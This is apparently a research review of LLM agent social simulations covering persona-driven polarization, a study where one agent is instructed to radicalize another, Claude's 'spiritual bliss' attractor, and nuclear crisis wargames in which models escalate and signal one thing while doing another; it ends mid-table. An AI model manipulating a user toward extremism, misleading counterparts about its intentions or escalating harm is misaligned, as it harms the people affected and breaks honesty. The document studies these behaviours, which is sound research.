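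Telling the model to ignore politics may not help. Michailidis and colleagues cite evidence that an instruction such as "You never talk about politics" can make the subject more prominent.

To test whether other interests would compete with politics, the researchers added "You love soccer" to half of the personas and "You hate soccer" to the other half. This did not reduce political polarization in any condition. As the researchers removed political statements from the personas, the agents divided more over soccer, which fits the idea that the remaining statements then have more influence. But this effect soon leveled off, and soccer never divided the agents as much as politics did.

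One sentence about soccer is a weak test, and a love of soccer may rarely matter to an agent reading the news. Another possible explanation, closer to what Chang and colleagues suspect, is that the models rely on a stereotype. They were trained on a great deal of text about hostile Democrats and Republicans, so the word "Democrat" may be enough to produce one, however prominent politics is in the persona. The personas Chang and colleagues used had no love or hate lists, only a party label among four other traits, and the models still produced too much segregation. An experimenter could compare the two explanations by adding a line about how much each topic matters to the respondent. Agents who care little about politics should start to mix if its prominence is the problem, but will mostly keep segregating if the stereotype is.

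Other evidence also suggests that personas exaggerate partisanship. Bisbee and colleagues, whom Michailidis and colleagues cite, had a model answer thermometer questions using personas from the same survey. The model's average answers resembled those of real respondents, but its answers for particular groups were more partisan than those groups' real answers. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that personas made from interviews might work better, since people in interviews mostly talk about what matters to them.

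### How much of the 2025 conclusion survives

The same platform architecture produced both a segregated network and a fairly mixed one, depending on a few sentences in the personas, so the original claim that the architecture causes partisan segregation is too strong. The architecture may still be necessary for segregation, because agents can only segregate themselves if they can choose whom to follow. The advantage of partisan agents was small to begin with, and it also depends on the personas.

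The finding about unequal attention is better supported. Already popular accounts get seen more and so gain more followers, and this should happen whatever their politics. Attention remained fairly unequal even with the chronological feed. But changing the feed reduced this problem more than the others, which counts against the argument that the problems lie deeper than the algorithm. Michailidis and colleagues did not report how followers were distributed, so the personas could affect this inequality too.

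The six reforms may also work better on people than they did on these agents. If the agents are more partisan than real users, the small effects could be underestimates rather than the upper bounds Larooij and Törnberg assumed. Real users do respond to some changes of this kind, as Piccardi and colleagues found when they reranked hostile posts on X.

### Other settings that change the result

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, published in May 2026, tested five experimental design choices other than personas in a simulated echo chamber. Its 100 agents discussed whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Their opinions and network were fixed, so they could vary only in whose posts they reposted or replied to. Each run lasted 15 rounds, and the main results come from 30 runs of GPT-5.2 for each setting.

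The researchers measured how far agents kept to their own camp with stance assortativity:

r = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

The observed share is the proportion of reposts and replies that stay within a camp, and the expected share is what that proportion would be if agents ignored opinion. A score of 0 means agents mix at random, and 1 means they never engage with another camp.

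Three of the five settings changed the outcome:

- **The starting network.** With more like-minded links at the start, assortativity rose from 0.142 to 0.247 and then 0.287. The share of interactions within a camp went from 46% to 54%.
- **Who held the best-connected positions.** When supporters of regulation held them, 76% of interactions stayed within a camp, compared with 69% when opponents did. Assortativity did not change significantly.
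- **The size of the feed.** Showing agents up to ten posts instead of five raised assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277.

How often agents were active and how many rounds they could remember had no significant effect.

In October, the same team published a larger study, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the echo chamber simulation with four models and also varied the layout of the personas. One version was a list of bullet points that gave the agent's opinion as a number from −2 to 2, with a key. The other gave the same information in ordinary sentences.

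With GPT-5.2, agents chose the same type of action in both versions 99.7% of the time, but the same person to respond to only 55.1% of the time. Agents whose personas were written in sentences interacted more with other camps, and assortativity was 0.194 lower, a bigger difference than that between the least and most segregated starting networks in May. The layout had almost no effect on assortativity with Claude Haiku 4.5. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, agents whose personas were written in sentences interacted less with other camps.

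Some of the May results did not recur in October. Doubling the feed changed GPT-5.2's assortativity by only 0.001, while making agents more active raised it by 0.068. A longer memory made a difference with the other three models. The team used different statistical tests in October, but this doesn't explain why the size of the feed effect changed so much. Researchers therefore can't rely on a fixed list of settings that are safe to ignore, even for a single model.

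Ye and colleagues also used the Prisoner's Dilemma to measure whether interaction magnifies the effect of a persona. In each of ten rounds, two players decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none. All agents had the same persona, which told them to maximize their long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit.

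Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when this persona was written as a paragraph and 23.0% of the time when it was written as a bullet list, a drop of 75 points. Against four fixed strategies, the same change of layout shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average. Layout also had a larger effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash when they played another agent, but for DeepSeek V3.2 the effect shrank from about 10 points against the fixed strategies to 1 point against another agent.

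Retaliation is a likely reason for the larger effect. Three of the four fixed strategies ignore what the other player does, whereas another agent can defect in return. Small differences in how two agents read their instructions can then grow over the rounds. The same could happen between partisan agents on a social network, but the experiments on personas don't show whether it does. Michailidis and colleagues measured the agents' attitudes before they interacted and their links afterwards, and would need to repeat the questionnaire at the end to see whether the agents had become more hostile.

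## Whether agents fix on their opponents' worst examples

Michailidis and colleagues' agents called the other party hypocritical, selfish and mean before they had read a single post. People can form a similar picture of their opponents online, because the posts that reach them are often about the other side's most extreme or least defensible members. Agents might also form this picture that way if they choose such posts to answer and share. The evidence so far is indirect, because the closest experiments measured how hostile a model's text is, not which posts it chose.

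### Why the worst cases spread

The blogger Scott Alexander gave a well-known explanation of why people fix on their opponents' worst examples in *The Toxoplasma Of Rage* (2014). One of his examples is PETA, an animal rights group that offered to pay the water bills of poor families in Detroit if they stopped eating meat. The offer made many people angry and got wide coverage. Vegan Outreach, a charity that does similar work without the stunts, gets almost no coverage. Alexander concluded that the more controversial something is, the more people talk about it.

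Political movements may become known for their most disputed cases in the same way. Alexander compares two black men whom US police officers killed in 2014, Eric Garner in New York and Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. Among white Americans with an opinion, 63% sided with Garner, but 73% sided with the officer who shot Brown. Garner died about a month before Brown, and people of all political views condemned his death, but Brown's death became the national story.

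Alexander suggests that people show loyalty by defending doubtful accusations, since agreeing with one that everybody believes reveals nothing about their allegiances. A doubtful case also gives both sides something to argue about, and each angry reply shows it to more people. On Tumblr, users who wanted to criticize a post had to republish all of it to their own followers, who then added their own insults. The essay's title compares this cycle to a parasite that passes back and forth between rats and cats, because each side's outrage provokes the other's. As a result, each side comes to know the other through the other's least defensible cases.

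Alexander chose his examples and did not sample cases that failed to spread, and the Brown and Garner cases differed in other ways besides how much people disagreed about them. He also argues that controversial campaigns drive people to the other side out of spite. Experiments have mostly failed to find such a backfire effect, but his argument about what spreads doesn't depend on it.

### What people share, and what they conclude from it

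Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, tested part of the argument on 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by US news outlets and members of Congress. They counted the words in each post that referred to the author's own side or the other side, such as "leftist" or the name of a Republican senator. Each additional word about the other side was associated with about 67% more shares, controlling for the account's audience size and other features of the post. Each negative emotion word was associated with only about 14% more shares, and words about the author's own side had no significant association with sharing. On Facebook, each word about the other side was associated with about 2.2 times as many "angry" reactions.

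The posts in this study are about opponents rather than by them, so partisans may learn about the other side largely from accounts on their own side. But counting words is a crude way to find the worst examples. One of the most shared conservative posts showed a supposed left-wing protester trying to punch someone, which is the kind of case Alexander meant. The count also included a widely shared liberal post that only announced President Trump's impeachment. The data are also correlational and don't show who shared the posts.

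Expressions of solidarity sometimes attract more engagement than hostility. Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, examined 62,118 Facebook posts by partisan US accounts from July 2024, when a gunman shot Donald Trump and Joe Biden gave up his re-election campaign. Before the shooting, hostile posts on conservative accounts got 43% more engagement than other posts, and posts expressing solidarity got 36% more. Afterward, solidarity posts got 53% more and hostile posts 20% more. Liberal accounts showed a similar reversal after Biden withdrew.

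*Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) found that in eight of nine countries, Twitter posts mentioning a user from the other side got less engagement than posts mentioning an ally. The difference was not significant in Canada, the ninth country. Posts about opponents may therefore attract an audience even where posts addressed to them do not.

People also overestimate the outrage behind the posts they see. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, Luo and colleagues asked people who had just tweeted about politics how outraged they felt, then showed the tweets to other people. Readers thought the tweeters were more outraged than the tweeters reported, especially readers who spent more time learning about politics on social media. According to Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think*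 (2023), the tweeters answered within 15 minutes of posting, and the 650 readers judged happiness more accurately than outrage.

The people who wrote the tweets may have understated their own anger, but Brady and colleagues also ran experiments that avoid this problem. They showed some participants a feed with more outraged tweets and others a more neutral one. Participants who saw the outraged feed thought users in general were more outraged and found new outraged posts more acceptable. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, corrected an error that had duplicated observations in three of the five studies and still reproduced all the reported effects. This reanalysis used the original data, so it doesn't show whether new participants would respond the same way.

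A small number of very active accounts probably contributes to the misjudgment. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025), participants guessed that 43% of Reddit users had posted a severely toxic comment, when the measured figure was about 3%. That figure counts only users who posted a comment that a classifier expected nine in ten people to find severely toxic, and it rises to 33% if the threshold is five in ten. Participants in the first of the three studies were nearly right about how much of Reddit's content came from the toxic accounts, guessing 38% when the measured share was 33%, so they seem to have misjudged how many of these accounts there are rather than how much they post.

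None of these studies recorded which opposing posts people saw and passed over. A test for agents needs that information, which is easy to collect in a simulation.

### Measuring which posts an agent picks

The software that runs a simulated platform can log every post it puts in an agent's prompt. An experimenter can therefore compare what the agent saw with what it answered or reposted. Someone who doesn't know how the agents responded first scores all the opponents' posts for extremity and marks the top tenth. The selection ratio is then

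Selection ratio = (share of replies and reposts that go to the marked posts) / (marked posts' share of what the agent saw)

If 30% of an agent's replies and reposts go to the marked posts, and those posts make up 10% of what it saw, the ratio is 30 / 10 = 3. A ratio of 1 means that the agent picks the marked posts as often as it would by chance, and a ratio below 1 means that it avoids them.

The ratio separates choosing such posts from being shown them. Suppose the marked posts are 10% of everything on the platform, but a feed that favors popular posts raises them to 30% of what an agent sees. An agent that answers posts at random will then send 30% of its replies to them. It will look obsessed with extremists, but its ratio will be 1, because the feed did all the selecting. The two effects multiply:

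(share of responses / share of all posts) = (share of feed / share of all posts) × (share of responses / share of feed)

If the marked posts make up 10% of all posts but 20% of the feed, and the agent gives them 40% of its responses, the feed and the agent each double the posts' share. The posts then get four times as much attention as they would in proportion to their number.

Homophily can hide the effect, because an agent that mostly ignores its opponents may still pick the worst of them when it does respond. Say an agent sees 100 posts, including 50 by opponents, and 5 of those 50 are marked. It responds 20 times, including 4 times to opponents, and 2 of those 4 responses go to marked posts. Marked posts then get 10% of its responses and make up 5% of the posts it sees, so its ratio is 2. Among opponents' posts alone, marked posts get 50% of the responses and make up 10% of the posts,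 so the ratio is 5. The second ratio is a better test of Alexander's idea because it leaves out how strongly the agent prefers its own side.

A single agent's ratio is unreliable because it can be high by chance. If marked posts are 10% of the feed and an agent responds to 10 posts at random, it has about a 7% chance of responding to three or more marked posts, for a ratio of at least 3. The experimenter therefore has to pool results from many agents and runs. Shuffling the feed guards against a model that favors whichever post comes first. This test, too, needs a run without partisan personas.

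The experimenter also has to decide what "extreme" means, since a post can state an extreme view politely or a moderate view with insults. Most of Alexander's examples are of a third kind, claims that are hard to defend, and a toxicity score would miss many of them.

### The nearest evidence from models

Earlier simulations did not report this ratio. Piao and colleagues' agents read every message from their contacts, so they had no posts to choose between. Larooij and Törnberg found that more partisan agents got slightly more reposts, but that correlation does not separate reposts by allies from reposts by opponents.

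Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested for a more basic tendency to write well of "us" and badly of "them". They had 77 language models each complete 2,000 sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", and used a classifier to label the sentences positive, neutral or negative. Of the 56 models that received only those opening words, 52 were more likely to write positive sentences about "we", and 50 were more likely to write negative ones about "they". Overall, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher for "we", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher for "they". In samples of the human web text that developers use to train models, the corresponding figures were 68% and 70%.

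Models trained further to follow instructions or match human preferences generally showed less bias. Most agents run on models of this kind, so the figures for the full set probably overstate the bias an agent starts with. The comparison isn't exact, because many of these models needed a longer prompt that included a random sentence from the web. The bias also persisted in two collections of real conversations with chatbots, where the odds of a negative sentence were 57% higher for "they" than for "we" when the model was writing and 158% higher when the user was writing.

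Training on partisan text made the bias much stronger. Hu and colleagues gave several small, older models extra training on tweets by US Democrats and Republicans. Before this training, the odds of a negative sentence were 83% higher when it was about "they", and the odds of a positive one were 86% higher when it was about "we". Afterward, the figures were 550% and 361%. When they repeated the training on one model without the positive sentences about the author's own group and the negative ones about other groups, both biases returned to about their original level or fell below it.

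A model that writes harshly about "them" might also seek out posts that justify the harshness, but it might equally be harsh to every opponent. Hu and colleagues' tests can't settle which, because the models had no posts to choose from. "They" also often didn't refer to a political opponent; one of the neutral sentences, for example, was about a company that charges for research. Each test was a single completion, with nobody replying.

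Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, built a simulation that was closer to a real platform. They based their agents on Twitter users who had discussed Italy's 2022 election, copying each user's political coalition, level of activity and average toxicity. In each run, 100 agents posted, replied and followed one another for 21 simulated days. The agents ran on two versions of Meta's Llama models without the usual safety restrictions, so that they wouldn't refuse to discuss controversial subjects.

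The agents did not reliably reproduce who is hostile to whom in the real tweets. The researchers measured the toxicity of replies within each of the four coalitions and from each coalition to the others, then correlated the results with those from the real tweets. About 98% of the correlations within coalitions and about 97% of those between coalitions were not statistically significant. The result within coalitions is weak evidence of a mismatch, because with only four coalitions a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant. The result between coalitions is stronger evidence, because that comparison uses twelve values and needs a correlation of only about 0.58.

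Even a close match would have been hard to interpret, because the prompts set each agent's level of conflict and harsh language. The agents' tone still varied less than that of real users and leaned towards neutral. Composta and colleagues didn't report whether agents were more likely to respond to opponents' most toxic posts. But their simulator shows agents content before they decide what to do, so it might be possible to calculate the ratio from its logs.

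The uniform tone would make that calculation unreliable. If the most extreme tenth of posts hardly differs from the rest, the ratio will be close to 1 even for a model that would reply disproportionately to a vicious post. A better experiment would show every agent the same set of real human posts, including a known number of extreme ones, and record which posts each agent answers. Researchers could run it on current models with little compute because it needs no long simulation.

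Agents may or may not fix on their opponents' worst examples. Alexander's explanation depends partly on people wanting to look loyal to their own side, and an agent gains nothing from looking loyal unless its instructions or its feed reward that. But a persona that hates the other party might lead the model to choose posts that justify the hatred, and a memory that stores the worst of them would keep them in later prompts.

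Agents may also caricature their opponents without selecting extreme examples. If a model has learned a stereotype of hostile partisans from its training text, it may apply that stereotype whatever its feed contains. Hu and colleagues' extra training on partisan tweets had roughly this effect. Such an agent could treat every opponent as an extremist even with a selection ratio of 1.

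## Agents that agree with each other, and agents told to radicalize another

Most of the agents discussed so far had opponents to argue with or avoid. People can become more extreme without opponents, because discussion moves a group further in the direction it already leans. Language model agents do this only sometimes, but they become more extreme much more reliably when one agent has instructions to radicalize another. Copies of the same model with no instructions have tended to become friendlier, sometimes absurdly so.

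### A hundred agents in an echo chamber

In *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers*, Ohagi (2024) ran an early test with 100 agents, using 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The agents discussed whether AI should have human rights, and whether students with a master's degree should start a doctorate or get a job. Each agent had a stance from −2 to +2 and a reason of about 50 words, and 20 agents started at each stance. In each of ten rounds, every agent read the stances and reasons of five others, and the model then wrote the agent's new stance and reason.

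A parameter, α, set the strength of the echo chamber. For an agent on the positive side, the chance of hearing from another agent was proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−α(s_j − s_i)))

where s_i is the agent's own stance and s_j is the other agent's. At α = 1, an agent at +1 is about 15 times as likely to hear from an agent at +2 as from one at −2. It is also about one and a half times as likely to hear from an agent at +2 as from another at +1, so this echo chamber favors allies who are more extreme over allies who simply agree. At α = 0.5, both preferences are weaker.

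The table gives the average number of agents at each stance after ten rounds in English.

| Model and echo chamber | Human rights for AI | Doctorate or job |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, weaker (α = 0.5) | 100 moderately against | 100 for a doctorate |
| GPT-3.5, stronger (α = 1) | 69 moderately against, 31 moderately for | 85 strongly for a doctorate, 11 moderately for a job |
| GPT-4, weaker (α = 0.5) | 99 strongly against | 50 strongly for a job, 40 strongly for a doctorate |
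| GPT-4, stronger (α = 1) | 55 strongly against, 45 strongly for | 43 strongly for each, 11 neutral |

On AI rights, agents from both models agreed in the weaker echo chamber but split in the stronger one, though only GPT-4 agents moved to the extremes. On the doctorate, GPT-4 agents split even in the weaker echo chamber. The results were different in Japanese, where GPT-4 agents all became neutral about the doctorate and GPT-3.5 agents agreed with each other in every setting.

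The 99 GPT-4 agents that ended up strongly against AI rights had both come to agree and become more extreme. In a follow-up, Ohagi started 60% of the agents moderately in favor of AI rights and 10% at each of the other stances. With the weaker echo chamber, the whole group moved from this mild lean to strongly in favor, much as human groups become more extreme. Ohagi points out that someone could steer a group of agents this way by adding enough bots with one opinion.

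In the GPT-4 set-up for AI rights, opinions barely moved when every agent's persona described it as stubborn. When agents gave no reasons for their stances, two of three runs split even in the weaker echo chamber. Groups of ten agreed in every setting, because an agent that hears from five of the nine others can't avoid its opponents. Changing the number of partners to one or ten made no significant difference to the final stances.

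The agents' tone became calmer as they moved to opposite extremes. Ohagi had given the more extreme stances emotional reasons, some full of exclamation marks, but the models replaced these with polite ones after a single round. A researcher who measured only hostile language would have missed this polarization.

### More discussion without more extreme views

Liu and colleagues got a different result. Their four agents started between 0 and +3 and settled on a compromise. The researchers modeled their test on a 1969 experiment by Moscovici and Zavalloni, in which people rated their opinions, discussed them until they agreed, and then rated them again. They ran the simulation on three language models, each in eight versions with differently worded instructions.

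Liu and colleagues added one sentence at a time to every agent's profile to see what might produce group polarization. They expected four of the sentences to make the final ratings more extreme and the fifth, about conformity, to make them less extreme.

| What the added sentence tells agents | Change in average final rating | Speaking turns per run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | – | 2.5 |
| To say what they really think | +0.09 | 6.2 |
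| That new arguments are easier to agree with | +0.19 | 2.3 |
| That they care about the question | −0.08 | 3.8 |
| That the question is one of fact | −0.03 | 2.8 |
| That they don't want to hold up the group | −0.23 | 2.3 |

Only the conformity sentence had a clear effect, and it made the agents less extreme. The first sentence had no clear effect, even though it told agents not to land in the middle. Without any added sentence, 69% of individual ratings ended between 1 and 2. Having to agree doesn't fully explain this, because the people in the 1969 experiment had to agree too.

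The discussions were very short, however. With an average of 2.5 speaking turns among four agents, some agents must often have accepted the group's position without speaking. Even 6.2 turns is only about one and a half per agent, so a long argument might have had more effect. The results also varied with the instructions. With one wording of the profiles, the average rating fell by 0.44 with no sentence added, a bigger change than any of the five sentences caused.

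Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran longer conversations in which two copies of the same model discussed one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Each copy rated its own position from 1 to 5 after every turn. When neither copy had a side to defend, each model settled at its own rating. Grok 4.1 stayed fairly supportive of the statements under discussion, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below the midpoint. The copies did not simply push their initial leanings to the extremes.

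Ko and Geiping also assigned the copies opposite sides and had another model score how they argued. Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, scored 0.84 out of 1 for intensity and 0.84 for agreement, but only 0.03 for rebuttal. Its copies agreed forcefully even though they were supposed to be opponents, so intense language isn't a reliable sign of conflict.

These results may differ from Ohagi's because the agents heard from different kinds of partners. Two copies of one model usually start with similar views, so neither is likely to hear anything much more extreme than its own opinion. Ohagi's groups included agents at both extremes from the start. Meeting a few of these agents may be enough to produce Ohagi's results, since Ohagi found no significant difference between α = 0.5 and α = −0.1, a setting that slightly favors less extreme partners. But the studies also used different models, and nobody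 has tested newer ones in Ohagi's set-up.

### An agent with orders to radicalize

In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) deliberately paired an agent with an extreme partner. The first agent, the target, played a person. The researchers told the second, the influencer, to make one of the target's beliefs more extreme. Both ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Each of the 3,309 personas was based on one respondent to the 2024 General Social Survey, a large survey of US adults. One persona is Yolanda Cruz, a 34-year-old part-time administrative assistant who is slightly conservative and thinks you can't be too careful with people.

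The agents first chatted until the influencer had identified a belief that mattered to the target. The published examples are mostly mild, such as the belief that retirement improves quality of life. The target then named a related belief and, from a list of ten other beliefs, chose the one it cared about least. The list included the claim that tea is more relaxing than coffee. The software left this phase out of the transcript the agents saw later.

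In the main conversation, which lasted 30 turns, the influencer either strengthened the important belief, which the researchers call resonance, or promoted the unimportant one, which they call persuasion. Each condition had a control in which the influencer discussed the same belief neutrally. Every five turns, the target answered questions on six outcomes:

- how important the belief was
- the thermometer gap between the belief's supporters and its opponents
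- how much money it would give each month to support the belief
- how many hours a week it would spend on the belief
- whether it would join a protest for the belief that might turn violent
- whether it would go to war to defend the belief

The target's answers also stayed out of the transcript, so they could not affect the rest of the conversation.

To compare resonance with persuasion, Seckin and colleagues used a difference-in-differences:

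Δ = (R_U − R_C) − (P_U − P_C)

R is the average answer under resonance and P the average under persuasion. U marks an influencer free to use any tactic, and C marks the neutral control. Suppose the thermometer gap under resonance is 80 with the free influencer and 50 in the control, while under persuasion it is 45 and 30. The influencer then adds 30 points under resonance and 15 under persuasion, so Δ is 15. Comparing 80 with 45 directly would be misleading, because targets feel more strongly about an important belief whatever the influencer does.

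Persuasion raised all six outcomes relative to its control, though the effect on violent protest was small and took about ten turns to appear. Resonance had a larger effect on all six, and its advantage grew during the conversation. Seckin and colleagues report that Δ was positive from the start and attribute this to the targets' existing preference for the important belief. But that preference is also present in the control, so it should cancel out. The influencer's first few messages are a better explanation if the first questionnaire came after them.

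Under resonance, the target's answers about the related belief rose along with those about the important one, while its answers about the unimportant belief stayed low, so the target was not just giving higher numbers to every question. But some of the related beliefs were almost restatements of the important ones, and it would be strange for only one of such a pair to move. For example, one target believed that satisfying jobs make a big difference to well-being, and the related belief it named was that meaningful work is essential for happiness.

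The researchers also tested seven tactics for strengthening an important belief: stirring up emotion, giving emotional support, making the target feel empowered, agreeing, flattering, criticizing opponents, and making claims with or without evidence. All worked better than the neutral control, but none was best on every measure. Criticizing opponents led to the largest time commitments and the most acceptance of violence, but a smaller thermometer gap than the other tactics.

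The gap was smaller partly because the agents made mistakes. Some influencers criticized the belief itself instead of its opponents, and some targets confused the belief's supporters with its opponents when they answered. With this tactic, targets rated the opponents more warmly than the supporters in 4.3% of conversations, compared with about 2.5% overall. Without those cases, the gap was similar to the other tactics' gaps.

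The agreement tactic comes closest to showing whether agreement alone makes agents more extreme. The influencer could only agree with the target, and the target still became more extreme than in the control. But the influencer's instructions also gave it an extreme position. They set its feelings at 100 out of 100 towards supporters and 0 towards opponents, and said it spent 80 hours a week on the belief and would pay $10,000 a month for it. The neutral influencer's feelings were set at 50 towards both groups, and it would spend no time or money on the belief. The experiment therefore compares an extreme ally with an indifferent partner, and doesn't test an ally who is no more extreme than the target.

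The questionnaire covered the same feelings, hours and dollars that appear in the influencer's instructions. If the influencer mentioned its figures, some targets may simply have moved their answers towards those figures. The questions about violence are better evidence in this respect, because the instructions don't mention violence. But the answers to them depend on the wording, and a different version of the question about war gave different results.

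All of the outcomes are things the target said it would do while playing a character, with no real money to give or protest to join. Late in the conversations, 6–8% of targets under resonance broke character and said they were AI models, but excluding these answers did not change the overall pattern. The main results also held with Qwen3-8B, another small model, but larger models may respond differently.

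The experiment's biggest limit is that the influencer was instructed to radicalize the target and had a fixed position that the target could not soften. It shows that an agent with these instructions can push another towards extreme answers, but not that two ordinary agents would start doing this to each other. The result matters most for deliberate manipulation, such as an attack on a personal assistant that has learned its user's opinions and can spend their money, a risk that Seckin and colleagues also raise.

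### Two copies of one model with nothing to argue about

In May 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported on conversations between two copies of its Claude Opus 4 model that had no orders of this kind and were given prompts such as "You have complete freedom". According to the model's system card, a report on its testing, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence in 90–100% of the conversations. Then they thanked each other profusely. By 30 turns, most had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or blank messages that stood for silence.

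Across 200 of these conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic called this end point the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. The model also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though these tests gave it a task or a role. In one test, it started by planning a network on the dark web and finished with Buddhist phrases.

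Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) that the cause is a small bias that builds up when a model keeps responding to its own output. If each reply is 5% warmer than the last, the thirtieth is more than four times as warm as the opening message. If each is 5% cooler, the thirtieth is only about a fifth as warm. Claude's bias was toward warmth, and the two copies had nothing to disagree about, but a model that answered every insult with a slightly worse one would escalate in the same way.

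The conversations became this strange partly because they could not end. When Anthropic allowed the copies to stop, they did so after about seven turns, usually with thanks but without the spiritual part. Seckin and colleagues' influencer was instructed never to say goodbye, so its targets could not easily end the conversation either.

Later Claude models behave differently. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic reported on 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. The blissful ending appeared in 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. Conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and between copies of Opus 4.6, most often ended with the copies exchanging single emojis (66% and 57% of conversations). In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the copies remained coherent but kept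 talking about being unable to finish. The set-up was the same for every model, so the differences must come from the models themselves.

Models other than Claude also reach the blissful ending. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, had six models from different developers talk to themselves for 60 messages, and several of them reached it. The models responded safely to harmful requests more often after a conversation than before one, and those that had reached the blissful state gave the safest responses overall.

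## Simulated nuclear crises

Unlike agents in most of the experiments so far, agents in a simulated nuclear crisis often have something to gain from hostility, because a side can win by escalating further than its opponent. In the best-known tournament of this kind, at least one side crossed the threshold for using nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Other tests suggest that the rules and instructions contributed more to this result than the agents' reactions to each other.

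In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight agents govern fictional countries for 14 simulated days. The agents sent each other messages and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. In each run, all eight agents used the same model, and the researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five showed some escalation, and most escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict. The agents tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. But the instructions described some countries as wanting to change the world order, so the researchers had supplied part of the conflict. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple interventions reduced escalation in a similar wargame.

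Unlike Rivera and colleagues, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had human players for comparison. Their wargame was about a crisis between the US and China and had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models in that game could be more aggressive than national security experts and responded differently when the scenario changed.

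### Twenty-one games between three models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers that resemble the US and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, the model assesses the situation, predicts the opponent's next move, and then chooses a signal and an action. It uses the signal to announce what it intends to do, but its action can be different. Both sides move at once, and neither sees the other's signal until the turn is over. A signal can therefore build or ruin a model's reputation but can't warn the opponent about the current turn.

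The escalation ladder has 30 options. Eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returns all forces to their starting positions. The rest range from diplomatic protests through conventional war to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centers. Each option has a number, which the models don't see, from −95 to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Payne counts 125 or higher as nuclear signaling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, and 450 or higher as tactical nuclear use.

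Territory goes to the side that escalated more, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points wins the game immediately. Otherwise, the side with more territory wins when time runs out. Twelve games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could last up to 40.

Every action at 125 or above also has a 5–15% chance of an accident, which moves it one to three rungs higher on the ladder. Only the side that had the accident learns that the escalation was unintended.

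Each agent can see what its opponent signaled and did over the last five turns. If the opponent went far beyond its signal with a nuclear-level action, the software keeps a record of this betrayal for longer. The record loses about 15% of its weight each turn, so about 44% remains after five turns and 20% after ten.

### What the models chose

Both sides engaged in nuclear signaling in 95% of games. Claude crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The mildest action they took was to return to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

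The figures for tactical use are probably somewhat too high. They cover every action from 450 up, but the options at 850 and 950 are only threats to attack cities. They also count every game that included at least one such action. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that no more than 11% of any model's actions were at or above the tactical level.

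The post mainly objects to the accidents, which could only make an action more severe and occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Payne's totals count the results as the models' own behavior. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, once after choosing a series of tactical strikes (725) and once after choosing a final warning (950), which was only a threat.

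The most striking result, which accidents don't explain, is how much GPT-5.2 changed when it had a deadline. The median of the highest level it reached in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Replacing the two accidental wars with the levels GPT-5.2 had chosen lowers the second figure only to about 790. GPT-5.2 also lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one.

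Claude and Gemini barely reacted to deadlines. Claude's average action rose from 187 to 198 and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180, while GPT-5.2's rose from 78 to 200. The results therefore show a large deadline effect only for GPT-5.2, based on 14 games.

### How a reputation for restraint misled Gemini

One of GPT-5.2's wins shows how an agent can lose by treating restraint as weakness. Both sides were told that the enemy wanted to overthrow their government, and the deadline was turn 20. GPT-5.2 was behind on territory.

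| Turn | What GPT-5.2 signaled | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Moving tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) | The same (175) |
| 18 | A nuclear threat (350) | A conventional assault (80) |
| 19 | Multiple tactical nuclear strikes (725) | The same (725), which an accident raised to all-out war (1,000) |

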